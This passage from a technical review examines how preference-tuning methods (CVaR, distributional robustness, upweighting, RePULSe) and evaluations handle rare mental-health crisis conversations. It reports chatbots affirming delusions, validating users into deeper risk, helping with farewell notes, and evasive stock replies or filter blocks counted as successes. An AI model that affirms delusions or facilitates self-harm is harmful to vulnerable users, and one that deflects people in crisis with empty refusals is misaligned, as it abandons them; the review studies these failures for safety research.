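Other methods need no groups because they pick out the worst individual outcomes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the worst α share of cases. Suppose nine replies in ten score 2 and the tenth scores −8, so the mean is 1. CVaR is −8 at α = 10% and −3, the average of −8 and 2, at α = 20%. At α = 100%, it equals the mean.

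For training, it helps to write CVaR as the solution to a small optimisation problem:

CVaR_α(Z) = max_η { η − E[ max(η − Z, 0) ] / α }

Here η is a threshold. Outcomes above it have no influence, and the shortfall of each outcome below it is multiplied by 1/α. With α = 20% and η = 2 in the example, only the reply that scored −8 falls short, by 10 points. That reply occurs a tenth of the time, so the average shortfall is 1 point and the expression equals 2 − 1/0.2 = −3, as before.

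*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its algorithm generates a batch of replies to different prompts and scores them. It first updates the model on the whole batch, so that the model also learns from successful replies, then gradually narrows the selection to the lowest-scoring share α. It adjusts β using only the KL of the selected replies. Averaging KL over difficult conversations is more informative than averaging it over the whole batch, but it can still hide differences among those conversations.

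The tests covered completing film reviews positively and continuing text without toxicity, mostly with GPT-2. On the most toxic prompts, the average non-toxicity score rose from 1.69 with standard training to 2.06 with risk-averse training on one dataset, and from 2.56 to 2.83 on another. On the most negative film reviews, the larger GPT-J's score improved from −1.51 to −1.11, based on a single run. Risk-averse training also made GPT-2 slightly less fluent. Its perplexity on positive reviews, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

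Training on the worst outcomes did not lower the average score in these tasks. When Chaudhary and colleagues reduced α from 40% to 20%, the average score on film reviews rose from 1.57 to 1.76, and perplexity rose further. But the scores came from classifiers that detect negativity or toxicity directly, so the worst replies did get the lowest scores.

### How much of the tail could be crisis conversations

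At α = 10%, the tail is a tenth of all replies. With p = 0.0005, crisis conversations can fill at most 0.0005/0.10, or 0.5%, of that tail, even if they all score terribly. The table shows how small α must be for crisis conversations to make up much of the tail, assuming one reply per conversation.

| α | Largest possible crisis share of the tail | Replies in the tail, from a batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
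| 10% | 0.5% | 102 |
| 1% | 5% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.05% | 100% | about one every two batches |

Pooled CVaR thus raises the influence of crisis conversations by at most a factor of 1/α. A large gain is possible at α = 1%, where the limit is 100, but a much smaller α would leave almost nothing to train on. The developer could instead calculate CVaR within the crisis group, but that again requires identifying crises.

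These figures depend on harmful replies scoring badly. In the newsreader example, the questioning replies have the lower score, so they are more likely to enter the tail, and training on the tail would treat them as failures. To use CVaR for safety, a developer would have to apply it to a cost model that detects such harm.

### One model for several levels of caution

The best α depends on how a developer will use the model, and changing α normally requires a new training run. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input. A small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters, which adds about 1% to the parameter count. A second network predicts the CVaR threshold for each prompt and α.

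They trained on five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested on values in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. The table shows average scores from a harm model on a safety task, over the worst 20% and worst 80% of outcomes. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
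| Trained separately for the α tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model nearly matched the separate ones. A different AI judge rated the separately trained models safer in 52% to 56% of comparisons. Training for α = 0.1 did not worsen results on this task, even over the worst 80%. It did on film reviews, where the average probability a classifier gave to a completion being positive, over the worst 80%, was 0.79 for the model trained at α = 0.1 and 0.89 for the one trained at α = 0.9.

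Liu and colleagues define the tail differently from Chaudhary and colleagues. They take the worst α share of replies to each prompt, then average the results over prompts:

E_x[ CVaR_α( r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ) ]

This gives more influence to a reply that is rare within its conversation, such as a harmful answer the model gives only 1% of the time. Rare conversations gain no influence, because the outer average still weights crisis conversations by p.

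For a tabular model, this objective has the same optimum as ordinary tuning at every α. At that optimum, the reward minus the penalty equals β ln Z(x) for every reply, so the average over the worst share of replies equals the overall average. No other policy can do better, because its overall average would be below β ln Z(x) and its tail average can't exceed its overall average. In the newsreader example at β = 1, the model would affirm the delusion 23% of the time at every α. The large differences in the table must therefore come from shared parameters, incomplete training or differences between the training algorithms. They are evidence that risk-averse training can help in practice, but not that it can correct a reward that favours the wrong reply.

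Liu and colleagues leave open how a developer should choose α. For medical and other high-stakes uses, they recommend restricting α to a tested range and adding external safety filters and human oversight. A developer who could recognise crisis conversations could also lower α only for those.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

CVaR still reduces the outcomes to one number. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues propose Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the tuned model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, meaning the tuned model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every quantile, including the median and the 99th percentile.

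Dominance would be a strong guarantee if it held in each conversation, but RAD pools all conversations when it builds the cost distribution, drawing a prompt from the training mix and then a reply. Harm can therefore move from one context to another without affecting the comparison. In this example, a harmful reply has a cost of 5, any other reply has a cost of −5, and p = 0.0005.

| Harmful replies | Reference model | Tuned model |
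|---|---|---|
| In ordinary conversations | 1% | 0.9% |
| In crisis conversations | 1% | 100% |
| Overall | 1% | 0.95% |

The tuned model fails everyone in a crisis, but it still satisfies dominance because it gives fewer harmful replies overall. Focusing on the worst 1% of outcomes would not reveal the problem either, since the tuned model also does better there.

The constraint that RAD enforces is weaker than dominance. With Q(q) for the cost at quantile q, it is

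∫ max( Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ

This constraint adds up the quantiles at which the tuned model is better and ignores those at which it is worse. Suppose the reference model's costs are always 0, and the tuned model's are −12 in 99% of cases and +20 in the rest. The sum is 11.88, which satisfies the κ = 10 used in the experiments, even though the worst 1% of replies are much worse. Any model whose average cost is at least κ below the reference model's meets the constraint, because leaving out the negative gaps can only increase the total. The unweighted version is therefore no stricter than a limit on average cost.

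Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the ignored gaps disappearing, and say these gaps typically approach zero near the end of training. They also offer weighted versions that emphasise the highest costs, with one weighting corresponding to CVaR.

Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B fit this analysis. The cost model rated 93% of replies from Safe RLHF as safe, 92% from unweighted RAD and 97% from the CVaR version. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, a GPT-4o mini judge preferred the CVaR version to Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The CVaR version had a slightly higher average cost than Safe RLHF, and its replies more often scored lower for helpfulness. Most of the versions that spread their weight more evenly across the quantiles were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. None of these results covers crisis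 conversations separately. A developer would have to apply the comparison within crisis conversations to prevent the exchange shown in the table.

### Robustness to a wrong reward

Group DRO accounts for the possibility that a rare context deserves more weight. Other robust methods keep the mix of conversations fixed and account for possible errors in the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) is an example.

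They assume the true rewards of the possible replies to each prompt may differ from the reward model's scores by up to δ in total. A standard robust method maximises the reward under the worst errors within that limit. They instead minimise the largest possible regret, the gap between the model's reward and the highest reward any model could get under the same true rewards.

Wang and colleagues use no KL penalty, so in the newsreader example, with scores of 2 for affirming and 1 for questioning, a model that only maximised the score would always affirm. With δ = 2, the standard robust solution is to affirm 50% of the time, and the regret solution is to affirm 75% of the time. The regret solution stays closer to always affirming because it relies more on the reward model's ranking.

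That is an advantage when the reward model ranks the replies correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret solution then earns at least as much true reward as the standard one, even if the scores are wrong. They tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on general chat prompts and measured the improvement with a separate reward model. The peak improvement was 1.43 points for the regret version, 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 0.79 for standard robust training, which was too pessimistic to learn much. But in a crisis where the reward model ranks the affirming reply first, the more pessimistic method does less harm.

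Neither approach gives crisis conversations extra weight. With a fully flexible model, the regret problem separates into one problem per prompt, so rarity has no effect on the solution. With shared parameters, training still averages over prompts. A developer could set a larger δ for crisis conversations, where the reward model is probably less reliable. Wang and colleagues' method already allows δ to vary, and their best version raised it for prompts where the model had moved further from its starting point. But raising δ only makes the model less certain, and in the example even a very large δ would leave it affirming the delusion half the time.

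### Small groups and evasive replies

A group objective can remove the crisis group's small share from the formula, but it can't supply the missing data. Suppose the group has only 13 pairs, about as many as a random sample the size of SafeDPO's dataset would include. If we assume that the losses on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the group's average loss would have a standard error of about 0.14. That is larger than the 0.11 difference between ignoring the labels and fitting them in the newsreader example. If the group received all the weight, each pair would also have about a thirteenth of the total influence on training, so one mislabelled pair could substantially distort it.

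The algorithm of Ramesh and colleagues would be particularly unstable with such a small group. The factor N/N_g was at most about 8 in their survey experiment but would be 2,000 for crisis conversations. With η = 0.001, a single crisis pair with a loss of 0.69 would multiply the group's weight by about 4, whereas a pair from their smallest group would raise that group's weight by less than 1%. Drawing a fixed number of crisis pairs for every batch would reduce these jumps, but the model would then train on the same 13 pairs repeatedly.

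A pessimistic objective can also favour evasive replies. Suppose a model can either engage with a suicidal user or give a stock message with a helpline number. Engaging scores 3 points nine times in ten and −5 when it goes wrong, while the stock message always scores 0. Engaging has the higher mean, 2.2 points, but its CVaR at α = 10% is −5, so the risk-averse choice is the stock message. The same holds for any α below about 27%.

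Whether this choice is a mistake depends on what the scores leave out. If a −5 stands for a reply that makes a suicide attempt more likely, caution may be right. But if the stock message ends the conversation and leaves the person alone, a score of 0 is too high. The developer would then need to count such evasions as harmful, as with a strict limit on every reply. If the stock message also scored −5, engaging would be at least as good at every α.

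## Giving rare crisis conversations more weight in training

A developer who can identify crisis conversations can simply decide how much they should count, without waiting for adaptive group weights to find them. This is upweighting, and it takes four main forms:

- sampling crisis conversations more often than they naturally occur
- multiplying their loss, so that each one has a larger effect on the model
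- writing new crisis conversations, or better replies to existing ones
- drawing more low-reward replies within a conversation, so that training can make them less likely

Sampling some conversations more often has the same effect, on average, as giving their loss more weight. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying a prompt's update by a weight is equivalent to training on a different mix of prompts, apart from a change in step size. To raise the influence of crisis conversations from 0.05% to 5%, a developer could sample them more often or multiply their loss by about 105. *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for adjusting training data, cites work that treats data selection as weighting with weights of zero and one.

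### What a hundredfold increase changes

The table applies that increase to the earlier examples. It assumes that the developer also measures KL and harm over the new mix.

| | Crisis share 0.05% | Crisis share 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on crisis KL, if the overall average is at most 1 nat | 2,000 nats | 20 nats |
| KL added to the average if harmful crisis replies rise from 1% to 90% | 0.0019 nats | 0.19 nats |
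| Harmful crisis replies allowed by an overall limit of one in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |
| Crisis KL in the one-parameter model | 45 nats | 1.3 nats |
| Harmful crisis replies at the KL-penalized optimum, if the reward favours them by 4 points | 36% | 36% |

A complete reversal needs only 3.8 nats, so a ceiling of 20 nats still permits it. But the reversal would now show up on a KL curve, and a model that failed in every crisis conversation would exceed the harm limit fiftyfold.

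The last row does not change because frequency cancels out in a fully flexible model. *EXACT* (2026) and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise derive the optimum one prompt at a time. Frequency cancels only if the weight applies to the penalty as well as the reward. If a developer multiplied only the reward by 100, that would in effect cut β from 1 to 0.01, and the model would give a harmful reply almost every time.

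Under an expected-cost constraint, however, the training mix affects the multiplier λ. In the earlier example with a single λ and a 1% limit on harm, raising the crisis share to 5% would cut the share of crisis replies that are harmful from 17% to about 10%.

The fall from 45 nats to 1.3 comes from shared parameters, and in that model the net gain in ordinary conversations (reward minus penalty) also drops, from 0.50 to 0.15. Adding the second parameter, which affects only crisis replies, removes this trade-off in the long run. With the same step size as before, the crisis KL then halves in about 440 steps at a 5% share, compared with about 7,300 at 0.05%. Ordinary conversations still improve more slowly at first.

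### More data for the reward model

Upweighting can also help the reward model, but only if the developer changes the reward model's training data as well. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* allows for preference comparisons that come from a different mix of prompts than the tuned model will face. A developer could fill the tuning stage with crisis prompts after training the reward model on hardly any. Tuning would then optimise crisis replies for scores based on very little crisis data.

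Suppose the reward model learns from 100,000 comparisons. Raising the share that concern crises from 0.05% to 5% increases their number from 50 to 5,000. In the newsreader example, annotators' preferences give the affirming reply a 1-point advantage. The additional comparisons reduce the standard error of that advantage from about 0.32 points to about 0.03, but the reward model still scores the wrong reply higher. The developer has to correct the labels separately, for example by asking clinicians to judge the replies.

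New examples can help because they can change the labels as well as the mix of training data, but they have to be the right examples. In the experiment where 2% of users were gameable, general safety data did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations.

### Sampling more often or multiplying the loss

The two methods have different effects once training uses random batches. If crisis conversations make up 0.05% of the data, most batches of 512 contain none. Multiplying their loss does not change that, so they would have no influence on most updates and a very large influence on the rest. Sampling them at 5% would put about 26 in a typical batch.

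Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that the two methods are equivalent when every update uses the whole dataset, but that loss weighting is noisier when updates use only part of it. Their variance formula implies that loss weighting is about six times as noisy in this example if all conversations produce gradients of similar size.

In a machine translation experiment with 600,000 sentence pairs for English to Romanian and tens of millions for English to French, oversampling Romanian led to faster learning than weighting its loss. But with heavy oversampling, the model began to overfit the Romanian data while it was still improving on French. A developer with only a few thousand crisis conversations would probably have this problem much sooner. If a run draws 25,600 crisis conversations from a pool of 256, the model trains on each one about 100 times.

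Their solution is to oversample heavily at first and then return to the natural mix. In a multilingual test, this raised translation scores for the rarest languages by 3.1 points over natural sampling and lowered them for the common ones by only 0.2. The second phase could be risky for crisis conversations, because in the one-parameter model, returning to the natural mix would take the crisis KL back to 45 nats within a few dozen steps. A developer would be safer keeping the share of crisis conversations raised until the end of training and adding new ones to limit repetition.

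### Whether weights keep their effect in large networks

A large network may eventually stop responding to loss weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early in training, but after enough passes over the data, they had no clear relation to how often a classifier predicted "dog".

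The explanation resembles the reason frequency cancels out in preference tuning. Weights matter when a model must make some mistakes, because they determine which mistakes raise the loss most. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it no longer has to trade one mistake against another. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of why the effect of the weights fades.

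Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameter values, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, each partly restored the weights' effect. Removing examples from one class also changed the classifier, but reweighting the loss to compensate did not. The weights' effect faded slowly. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, models with extreme weights took over 100 passes over the data to settle, whereas developers usually stop after three or four. Preference tuning seldom makes more than a few passes, so the weights should still matter when it ends. Their effect might fade in a very long DPO run, since DPO's loss has the same logistic form as a classifier's.

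Recent work on language models supports this. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics, without changing the data, raised the score on a mathematics test from 27.7 to 38.6 and slightly improved the score on a knowledge test. Larger weights eventually lowered the knowledge score. Most of these results come from single runs, and mathematics made up an eighth of the data, 250 times the illustrative share of crisis conversations.

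One proposed rule sets each domain's weight automatically, making it inversely proportional to the square root of the domain's loss. It worked well for knowledge, mathematics and code, but it gives less weight to a domain the model predicts badly. If crisis conversations had a high loss, the rule would downweight them, whereas group DRO would give them more weight.

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that giving more weight to prompts where the model mostly fails improved learning in runs that started from scratch. A program could check the answers in those tasks. In a crisis conversation, a faulty reward model could count failures as successes, and the same rule would then give that conversation less weight.

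### Drawing more low-reward replies

Even with many crisis conversations, training offers few chances to correct a rare harmful reply, because reinforcement learning directly lowers a reply's probability only when the model produces it. If one in 10,000 of a model's replies to these conversations is harmful, sampling eight replies to each of 25,600 conversations would produce only about 20 harmful ones.

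Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. They train a second model to produce replies that the first might give and that the reward model scores badly. Its target is

σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp( −k · r(x, y) )

where k sets how strongly low scores count. At k = 1, a reply that π gives once in 10,000 times, and that scores 9 points below the others, would make up about 45% of draws from σ. Each training step combines an ordinary reinforcement learning update with one that makes these low-scoring replies less likely. The extra term changes the objective within each conversation, so unlike a larger crisis share, it can lower the harmful rate even in a fully flexible model.

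In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, and researchers calculated the exact probability of a swear word or similar output. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level with nearly the same average reward.

The team then used a KL penalty in training chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very bad replies, but with the smaller model this held only where that rate was already low. RePULSe's extra replies roughly double the computing time per step, so the team gave every method the same number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates. In a test on just ten prompts, RePULSe also appeared to resist automated attacks better.

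These results are promising, but a reply counted as "bad" if it scored below a threshold on the same reward model that guided training. In the newsreader example, the reply that questions the delusion gets the lower score. At k = 1, about 96% of the replies drawn from σ would question the delusion, and RePULSe would make such replies rarer. RePULSe also doesn't change the mix of prompts, so a developer would still have to raise the share of crisis prompts separately.

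Zhao and colleagues did not test large models, and they expect the second model to learn less when the first rarely misbehaves. They also warn that the second model is in some sense trained to be harmful, so a leak could do damage. A capable model that had learned to produce the worst replies to suicidal users would need careful protection.

### OpenAI's October 2025 retraining

The best public evidence for targeted data in a widely used chatbot comes from OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5. OpenAI worked with clinicians and trained the model using detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. The table compares the update with the August version. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

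| Area | Compliant on hard tests, August | Compliant on hard tests, October | Fall in failures on those tests | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

The tests probably exaggerate the two largest gains. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. Almost any new model that makes different mistakes will score better than the old model on such a test. The live estimates avoid this problem and also show large improvements. Clinicians who compared the update with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies, depending on the area.

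OpenAI does not say whether it upweighted crisis conversations, what objective it used or whether it kept a KL penalty. It also reports no otherwise identical control run without the targeted data, though scores in other categories offer a rough substitute. In the addendum, the mental health score rose by 65 percentage points and the emotional reliance score by 47, while scores in categories such as hate, extremism and personal data changed by between −1 and +13. Something specific to the targeted areas evidently raised their scores. The evidence is weaker for self-harm, where the two scores rose by only 6 and 8 points, within the range of the other categories.

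Some of the gains did not last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the next default model, released in November, did slightly worse than the October version on the mental health and emotional reliance tests, though still better than the August one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a larger drop. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% with the June 2026 model to 90.1% with its August replacement. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in its online experiments and does not explain the drop. Targeted data added once may therefore not protect users through later rounds of training.

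### What extra weight can cost

A model that sees the same crisis conversations many times may learn their wording instead of what they have in common. If most examples mention suicide directly, it could respond well to those but miss the risk when a user gives away their possessions and asks how long a pet can be left alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which typically no single message reveals the risk, and reports significant gains on them. Such conversations would also be useful in training if the developer kept the test conversations separate.

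The opposite error is to treat ordinary sadness as an emergency. Suppose that 1% of people who make a certain bleak remark are in crisis. If the developer makes crisis conversations about 105 times as common relative to the rest, people in crisis account for about 52% of those remarks in the training data. A model trained on that mix could learn to offer a helpline to everyone who makes the remark, including a novelist writing dialogue. The developer can prevent this by also upweighting ordinary conversations that resemble crises, such as ones about grief, dark humour or fiction.

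Privacy limits how many real examples a developer can use. A person who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may not expect the conversation to become training data, and repeating the conversation a hundred times makes the model more likely to memorise its details. OpenAI's August 2026 documentation says its training data includes information from users, with filters to reduce personal information and harmful or sensitive content. These filters could also remove crisis conversations, making them even rarer. Conversations written by clinicians avoid much of the privacy problem, but they may be clearer and more explicit than what people in a crisis write.

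Finally, someone has to choose the weights, because data alone cannot determine them. Sun and colleagues define the best weight for a prompt as how much doing better on it would change a chosen measure of overall success, so the weights depend on the measure. Multiplying the loss by 105 treats an error in a crisis conversation as 105 times as important as the same error elsewhere. That may be far too little for a reply that encourages a suicide attempt and too much for one that is only awkward. Even clinicians, the obvious people to ask, agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply in OpenAI's review was desirable.

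## Recognising crisis conversations and testing whether protection held

A developer must find the crisis conversations in the training data before giving them more weight, a separate harm limit, a larger β or their own group in group DRO. A limit on every reply, or CVaR over all outcomes, works without a list of crisis conversations, but the cost model must then recognise harmful replies to people in crisis, which may be just as hard. To check whether any of these methods worked, the developer still has to find crisis conversations and judge the replies.

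### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of crisis messages and wrongly flags 1% of others. If crisis messages make up 0.05% of the total, a million messages divide as follows.

| | Crisis messages | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 999,500 |
| Flagged | 450 | 9,995 |

Only 450 of the 10,445 flags, or about 4%, are correct. For psychosis or mania, which account for 0.01% of messages, less than 1% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

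OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that get flagged. It tolerates some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. If 500 in a million messages are real crisis messages, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would add about 1,000 flags, twice the number of real crisis messages.

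A classifier can be useful in training even if 96% of the messages it flags are not crisis messages. Crisis messages are 86 times as common among the flagged messages as in the whole mix. If harmful crisis replies rose from 1% to 90%, the average KL would rise by at least 0.16 nats over flagged messages, compared with 0.0019 nats over all messages. Raising β for all flagged messages would hold back learning in only about 1% of ordinary conversations.

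A harm limit is more sensitive to false alarms. If the developer allowed 5% harmful replies among flagged messages, a model could reply harmfully in every crisis and still pass, because crises make up only 4.3% of those messages. Clinicians could remove the false alarms first. The classifier would flag about 1,045 prompts in a training set of 100,000, and a small team could read them all.

Reading the flagged prompts would not recover the crises that the classifier missed, and the missed tenth is unlikely to be a random sample of all crises. Suppose nine in ten disclosures of suicidal thoughts are direct and the rest are indirect. A classifier that catches 99% of the direct ones and only 9% of the indirect ones has an overall recall of 90%. Indirect disclosures would then get almost no extra protection, and a test that used the same classifier to find its cases would include very few of them.

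### What clinicians agree on

Classifiers and automated judges need human labels, and clinicians do not always agree on them. OpenAI reports that two experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If each expert erred independently and equally often, each would be right about 82–87% of the time. A single clinician's verdicts are therefore too noisy to confirm a failure rate of 1%.

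How often clinicians agree depends heavily on the question. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Pairs of clinicians chose the same severity level for suicide risk in only 65.7% of comparisons, but agreed 81.7% of the time on questions about identifying that risk and 98% of the time on questions about the chatbot's clinical judgement. A constraint that applies above a certain severity would therefore have a less clear boundary than one that applies to any sign of risk.

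Adding raters helps when their disagreement is random. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 94% of the time. Adding raters helps much less when they follow different standards. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians agreed least, 75.1% of the time, on whether a chatbot had identified the user's distress. Some thought the reply had to name the distress, while others accepted a reply that only implied it. A written rule would settle which standard to apply, although clinicians might still dispute the rule.

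### Risk that no single message reveals

Many people in a crisis never say so directly. In Transluce's tests, recent models were still willing to help with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and occasionally helped with farewell notes. Transluce observes that many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Fried and Mills (*AI safety gaps*, 2026) that models are not good at detecting distress in such requests.

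Mpathic, which AI developers pay to improve their models' replies in high-risk conversations, reached a similar conclusion with its mPACT benchmark. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that almost all the models Mpathic tested struggled with subtle signs of risk, and that their advice tended to get worse in long conversations.

Harm can also build up over replies that would each look acceptable alone. An audit of nine models, summarised in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health), found that concerning behaviour was often cumulative, with validation and reassurance gradually reinforcing whatever made the simulated user vulnerable. Intervening early reduced problems over the next five turns.

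That finding is a problem for a classifier that runs during the conversation. If the risk becomes visible only at the fifteenth turn, a stronger safeguard cannot apply to the first fourteen replies. In training, the developer can avoid this by labelling the whole conversation afterwards and giving all its replies the extra weight. But long conversations produce more false alarms. If errors were independent and each message had a 1% chance of a false alarm, an ordinary conversation with 40 user messages would have a 33% chance of at least one.

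Knowing the turn at which a model's replies become unsafe would help, but clinicians may not be able to judge this reliably. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label individual turns, their agreement was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The clinicians agreed much more about the final reply in the same conversations, with a kappa of 0.64. The team withdrew its measure of turn-by-turn decline.

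Automatic filters can also react more strongly to a user's agitation than to suicide planning. One model in *DistressBench* returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, which Rein and colleagues attribute to a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A benchmark that rewards refusals would count all of these empty responses as successes.

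### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails in fewer than 1% of crisis conversations. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations would be 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 conversations without a failure are enough for 95% confidence.

At a prevalence of 0.05%, a random sample would need about 600,000 messages to include 300 from users in crisis. For psychosis or mania, it would need about three million. Messages from the same conversation are not independent, so the true requirement is higher.

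The test can also reject models that meet the target. A model that failed in 0.5% of crisis conversations would meet the target, but it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 of them without a failure. To avoid rejecting such models, the developer would have to test more conversations and allow a few failures.

A large company has more than enough traffic, but someone has to find and judge the relevant messages. To find 300 real crises with the classifier from the earlier example, the developer would have to scan about 670,000 messages and have people read the roughly 7,000 it flags. This would be feasible, though the sample would leave out the kinds of crisis the classifier misses. The test would also come too late to protect the first users, because a new model has no live traffic before its release.

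Developers and outside evaluators therefore use selected or simulated conversations, which provide hundreds of relevant cases at once. To estimate the failure rate in live use from these tests, they would need to know how common each kind of case is. If a model failed in 20% of difficult crisis conversations and 0.5% of the others, and difficult ones made up 2% of all crisis conversations, the live failure rate would be about 0.9%.

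In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate live rates of misbehaviour directly. They simulated the deployment of four models in the GPT-5 series and compared the predicted rates with those seen after release. For GPT-5.4, they made the predictions before seeing the outcome. Their estimates were more accurate than ones based on deliberately difficult examples from real traffic, and the method also worked with public chat data. But if a simulation reproduces the natural mix of conversations, crises are as rare in it as in real traffic, so an evaluator would still need hundreds of thousands of simulated messages or a way to simulate crises separately.

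Selected tests and live measurements can also disagree. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 did worse on self-harm in simulated conversations but not in online experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says the company will investigate the discrepancy. Perhaps the simulated users behaved in ways that real users rarely do. Or the online experiments, for which OpenAI gives no sample size, may have been too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, an experiment would need about 2,300 crisis messages for each model, or 4.6 million messages of ordinary traffic.

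### What the newest evaluations found

The Transluce evaluation of August 2026 is the broadest independent comparison of older and newer models. It covered 77 variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 behaviours, and used automated judges to score the transcripts. Fried and Mills explain that the simulations drew on anonymised patterns from a week of real users' chats, not the conversations themselves.

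The newer models reinforced delusions and mania far less often than the older ones, almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and connected users to human support much more often.

These differences are too large to be sampling noise, but a near-zero rate is less precise than one might expect from 50,000 conversations. If Transluce divided them evenly, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each of the 157 simulated users. Conversations with the same simulated user are probably alike. If each user counts as one independent case, a variant with no observed failures could still have a failure rate of up to 1.9% among similar users.

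Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, because the consumer apps no longer offered them. Safeguards in the apps might have made the older models behave differently, which complicates the comparison over time. But for current models, Transluce found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer interface, apart from banners with crisis resources. This suggests that much of the improvement is in the models themselves.

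*DistressBench*, which Scale AI published in October 2026, measures whether a reply gives the user the support clinicians would want. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user messages for 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. A language model drafted a separate checklist for each conversation, and clinicians revised the checklists heavily. The checklists contain 6,901 weighted criteria in total. Three AI judges vote on whether the final reply meets each criterion.

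Rein and colleagues tested 25 models. The best satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model satisfied 71.4%. Reference replies that clinicians had edited with the checklist in front of them satisfied 98.7%.

| Aspect of the reply | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Identifies the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
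| Offers usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Models did much better at avoiding harm than at actively helping. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians specified. In a sample of 200 such conversations, models still offered some route to human help in 94.5%, and the problem was usually generic or incomplete guidance.

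The difference between avoiding harm and helping matters for preference tuning because an expected-cost constraint counts harmful replies. Unless the cost model also counted serious omissions, a reply that contains nothing harmful but does not calm the user down would satisfy both this constraint and a separate limit for crisis conversations.

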